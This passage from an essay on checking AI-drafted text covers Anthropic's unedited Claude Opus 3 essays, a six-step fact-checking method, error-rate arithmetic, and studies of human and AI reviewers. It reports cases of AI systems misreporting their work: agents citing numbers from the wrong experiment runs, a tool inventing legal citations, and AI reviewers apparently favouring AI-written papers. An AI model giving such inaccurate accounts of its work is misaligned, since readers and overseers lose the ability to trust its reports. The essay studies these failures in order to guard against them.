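The other experiment involves Claude Opus 3, the model Shanahan had talked to, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. In interviews about its retirement, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic suggested a blog. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promises weekly essays for at least three months. Under its terms, staff review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and they set "a high bar for vetoing any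 content". Anthropic also says that the model does not speak for the company and that the company does not necessarily endorse the model's claims.

| | Claude Explains (2025) | Claude Opus 3's essays (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the text? | Subject experts and editors | Anthropic staff |
| Did people edit it? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic adopt the claims? | Yes, through the joint byline and product advice | No |
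| Could readers tell which words were the model's? | No | Yes |

The essays are a good example of text that is read before publication but not edited. It is uncertain whether they are reviewed in the stricter sense, because Anthropic did not explain whether its staff check facts or what would justify a veto. A poem or a reflection on retirement contains little to check, but Anthropic also planned to try giving the model news or company updates to write about. If an essay claimed that Anthropic keeps every retired model available, many readers would believe it, although the company says its capacity to do so is limited.

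A retired model can't publish its own correction as a human columnist can, so Anthropic has even more reason to answer for the essays than a British newspaper has to answer for an outside columnist's article. It could attach a note to any false statement about the company without breaking its promise not to edit. Anthropic also intended to vary the prompts, so readers need to see an essay's prompt before treating the essay as evidence about the model.

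### A check in six steps

If the laboratory wants to publish an AI draft as its own account, it could check the draft like this:

1. List every factual claim. "Our new coating makes batteries last 12% longer" contains three: the coating is new, batteries last longer, and the difference is 12%. Then go through the technical report and list anything important that the draft omits.
2. Trace each claim to a page, table or test run, and confirm that the source describes the same thing.
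3. Have someone who knows the work approve or reject the text. The EU's labelling exemption likewise requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge.
4. Freeze the approved text by saving a copy. Any later version, including a shorter one or a translation, goes back to the reviewer.
5. Name the person responsible for publishing it, who must have the power to refuse.
6. Keep a public change log that gives the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change.

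For the battery post, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Claim or omission | What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The coating is new | It is a thinner version of one already on sale | Reject |
| Batteries last longer | Nobody measured battery life | Reject |
| The difference is 12% | Capacity loss fell by 12% in 40 small cells at 25 °C over 300 cycles | Accept only with these conditions |
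| Omitted: the result at 45 °C | Page 31 reports no difference | Add |

If the laboratory insists on unedited text, the chemist can't make these repairs herself. She has to ask for a new draft and check it from the beginning. Editing is usually simpler, and few readers need a company's product news in a model's exact words.

Tracing is the step most worth doing slowly, because a false claim often contains a real number taken from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The share was 81% when weighted to represent all the claims in those papers. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the number came from a baseline run.

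A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones.

The same kind of error occurs outside research. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, mentions an AI-drafted message that credited a real lawyer with a real appeal court decision that he had written about but never litigated.

### The arithmetic of 200 summaries

Suppose an organization publishes 200 AI summaries a year without review, and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. It should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 summaries with serious errors a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

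If each of 200 summaries has a 5% chance of containing an error, checking 20 at random gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of catching at least one. (A 95% chance would require checking 59.) But the 180 unchecked summaries would still contain nine errors on average, so about nine in ten errors would be missed. Finding no errors would not be very reassuring either, because even if the true error rate were 14%, a sample of 20 would contain none about 5% of the time. Sampling is better for noticing that a new model or prompt has made the summaries much worse.

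The errors may not be independent, because a model given the same prompt can repeat one mistake in many summaries. The expected number of errors would still be ten, but an error-free year and a year with 30 errors would both be more likely than the formula implies.

If a reviewer reads all 200 summaries and catches 80% of the errors, two errors would still get through in an average year, and the chance of an error-free year would be only 13%. So an organization that reviews everything still needs a change log.

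### Do people approve drafts too readily?

The 80% may be optimistic because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, often to save mental effort. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes two kinds of resulting error. A reviewer can accept a false statement by the AI system, such as "12% longer", or fail to notice a problem that the system missed, such as the absent result at 45 °C.

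Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how the material given to reviewers affects their judgments of AI-generated answers. They asked 162 people to judge answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant passages, and a third group had an AI-written explanation.

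| Material | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The estimates follow from the groups' average acceptance and accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. By the same calculation, people with passages also rejected about 16% of the correct answers. People with AI explanations were as confident in their judgements as the others.

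The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the system to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and a chemist whose name will appear on the page may be more careful. Still, the result is a good reason to give her the source instead of an AI system's opinion of the draft. She should have the whole report, because on answers that summarized larger parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with AI explanations.

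Imperfect review can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI-drafted medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot.

### Does review cost more than the text saves?

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff had to edit nearly all the drafts, and the time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

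A rough calculation can compare the time needed to review AI-written summaries with the time needed to write them by hand. If each summary contains 20 factual claims and each claim takes 46 seconds to check, as in the full-article group, checking one summary takes about 15 minutes and checking 200 takes 51 hours. A technical report is harder to search than a news article, so suppose checking takes three times as long, or about 150 hours a year. AI drafting with full review then saves about 450 hours a year if writing a summary by hand takes three hours, but saves nothing if a good writer needs only 45 minutes.

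Skipping the review shifts the burden to other people, such as Madison Williams-Hoffman in the Elsevier case. If a summary isn't worth 45 minutes of a knowledgeable person's time, the organization can publish the report's abstract instead, or write fewer summaries.

### Could AI do the checking?

*GauntletScore* argues that a safeguard does not scale if it depends on a tired person remembering to check. Its program stores each piece of evidence with its source and combines the evidence by a fixed rule, so a person can see how it reached a verdict. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment that gives this argument some support. At a machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw that GPT-4 could find.

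AI is good at comparing a simple sentence with a source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to split news summaries into single claims and compare each with the original article. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences, while two people working separately agreed on 87% of a smaller set.

The people settled their disagreements before anyone compared the model's verdicts with theirs, so this result does not mean that the model did better than they did. If each person was right in half of the disagreements, each would have matched the final labels about 93.5% of the time. The model was therefore about as good as one careful person, and much faster.

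A language model is a less reliable checker when a claim is subtly wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators. It recognized about 95% of the properly supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them real numbers attached to the wrong result. A simpler program that compared the words around each number accepted only seven of the unsupported numbers, but it could confirm only about a quarter of all the claims. Many of the claims it could not confirm were sound, so a person has to check those before deleting them.

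Checking criticism of research is harder still. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested AI fact-checkers on 6,466 items from peer reviews, 308 of which contained errors. Given one faulty item and one sound one, the checkers would have rated the faulty one as more suspect about 63% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. On AI-written reviews, the figure ranged from 63% to 68% across models, but those reviews contained only 30 errors.

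An AI checker may also rate AI writing too highly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human-written ones. For the 15 pairs of papers where that gap was largest, human judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their verdicts and the AI paper in 33.3%. Those pairs were extreme cases, and the scores measured overall quality, so this is only weak evidence that AI checkers are biased when checking facts.

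It is most sensible for an AI system to list the claims and find the relevant passages, and for the chemist to judge each claim before she sees the system's verdict. If her judgment differs from the verdict, she goes back to the report. The system then does the tedious searching without giving her the kind of explanations that misled people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

Some courts also want a person to do the final check. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a human verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* describes an earlier case in which a federal court sanctioned three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.
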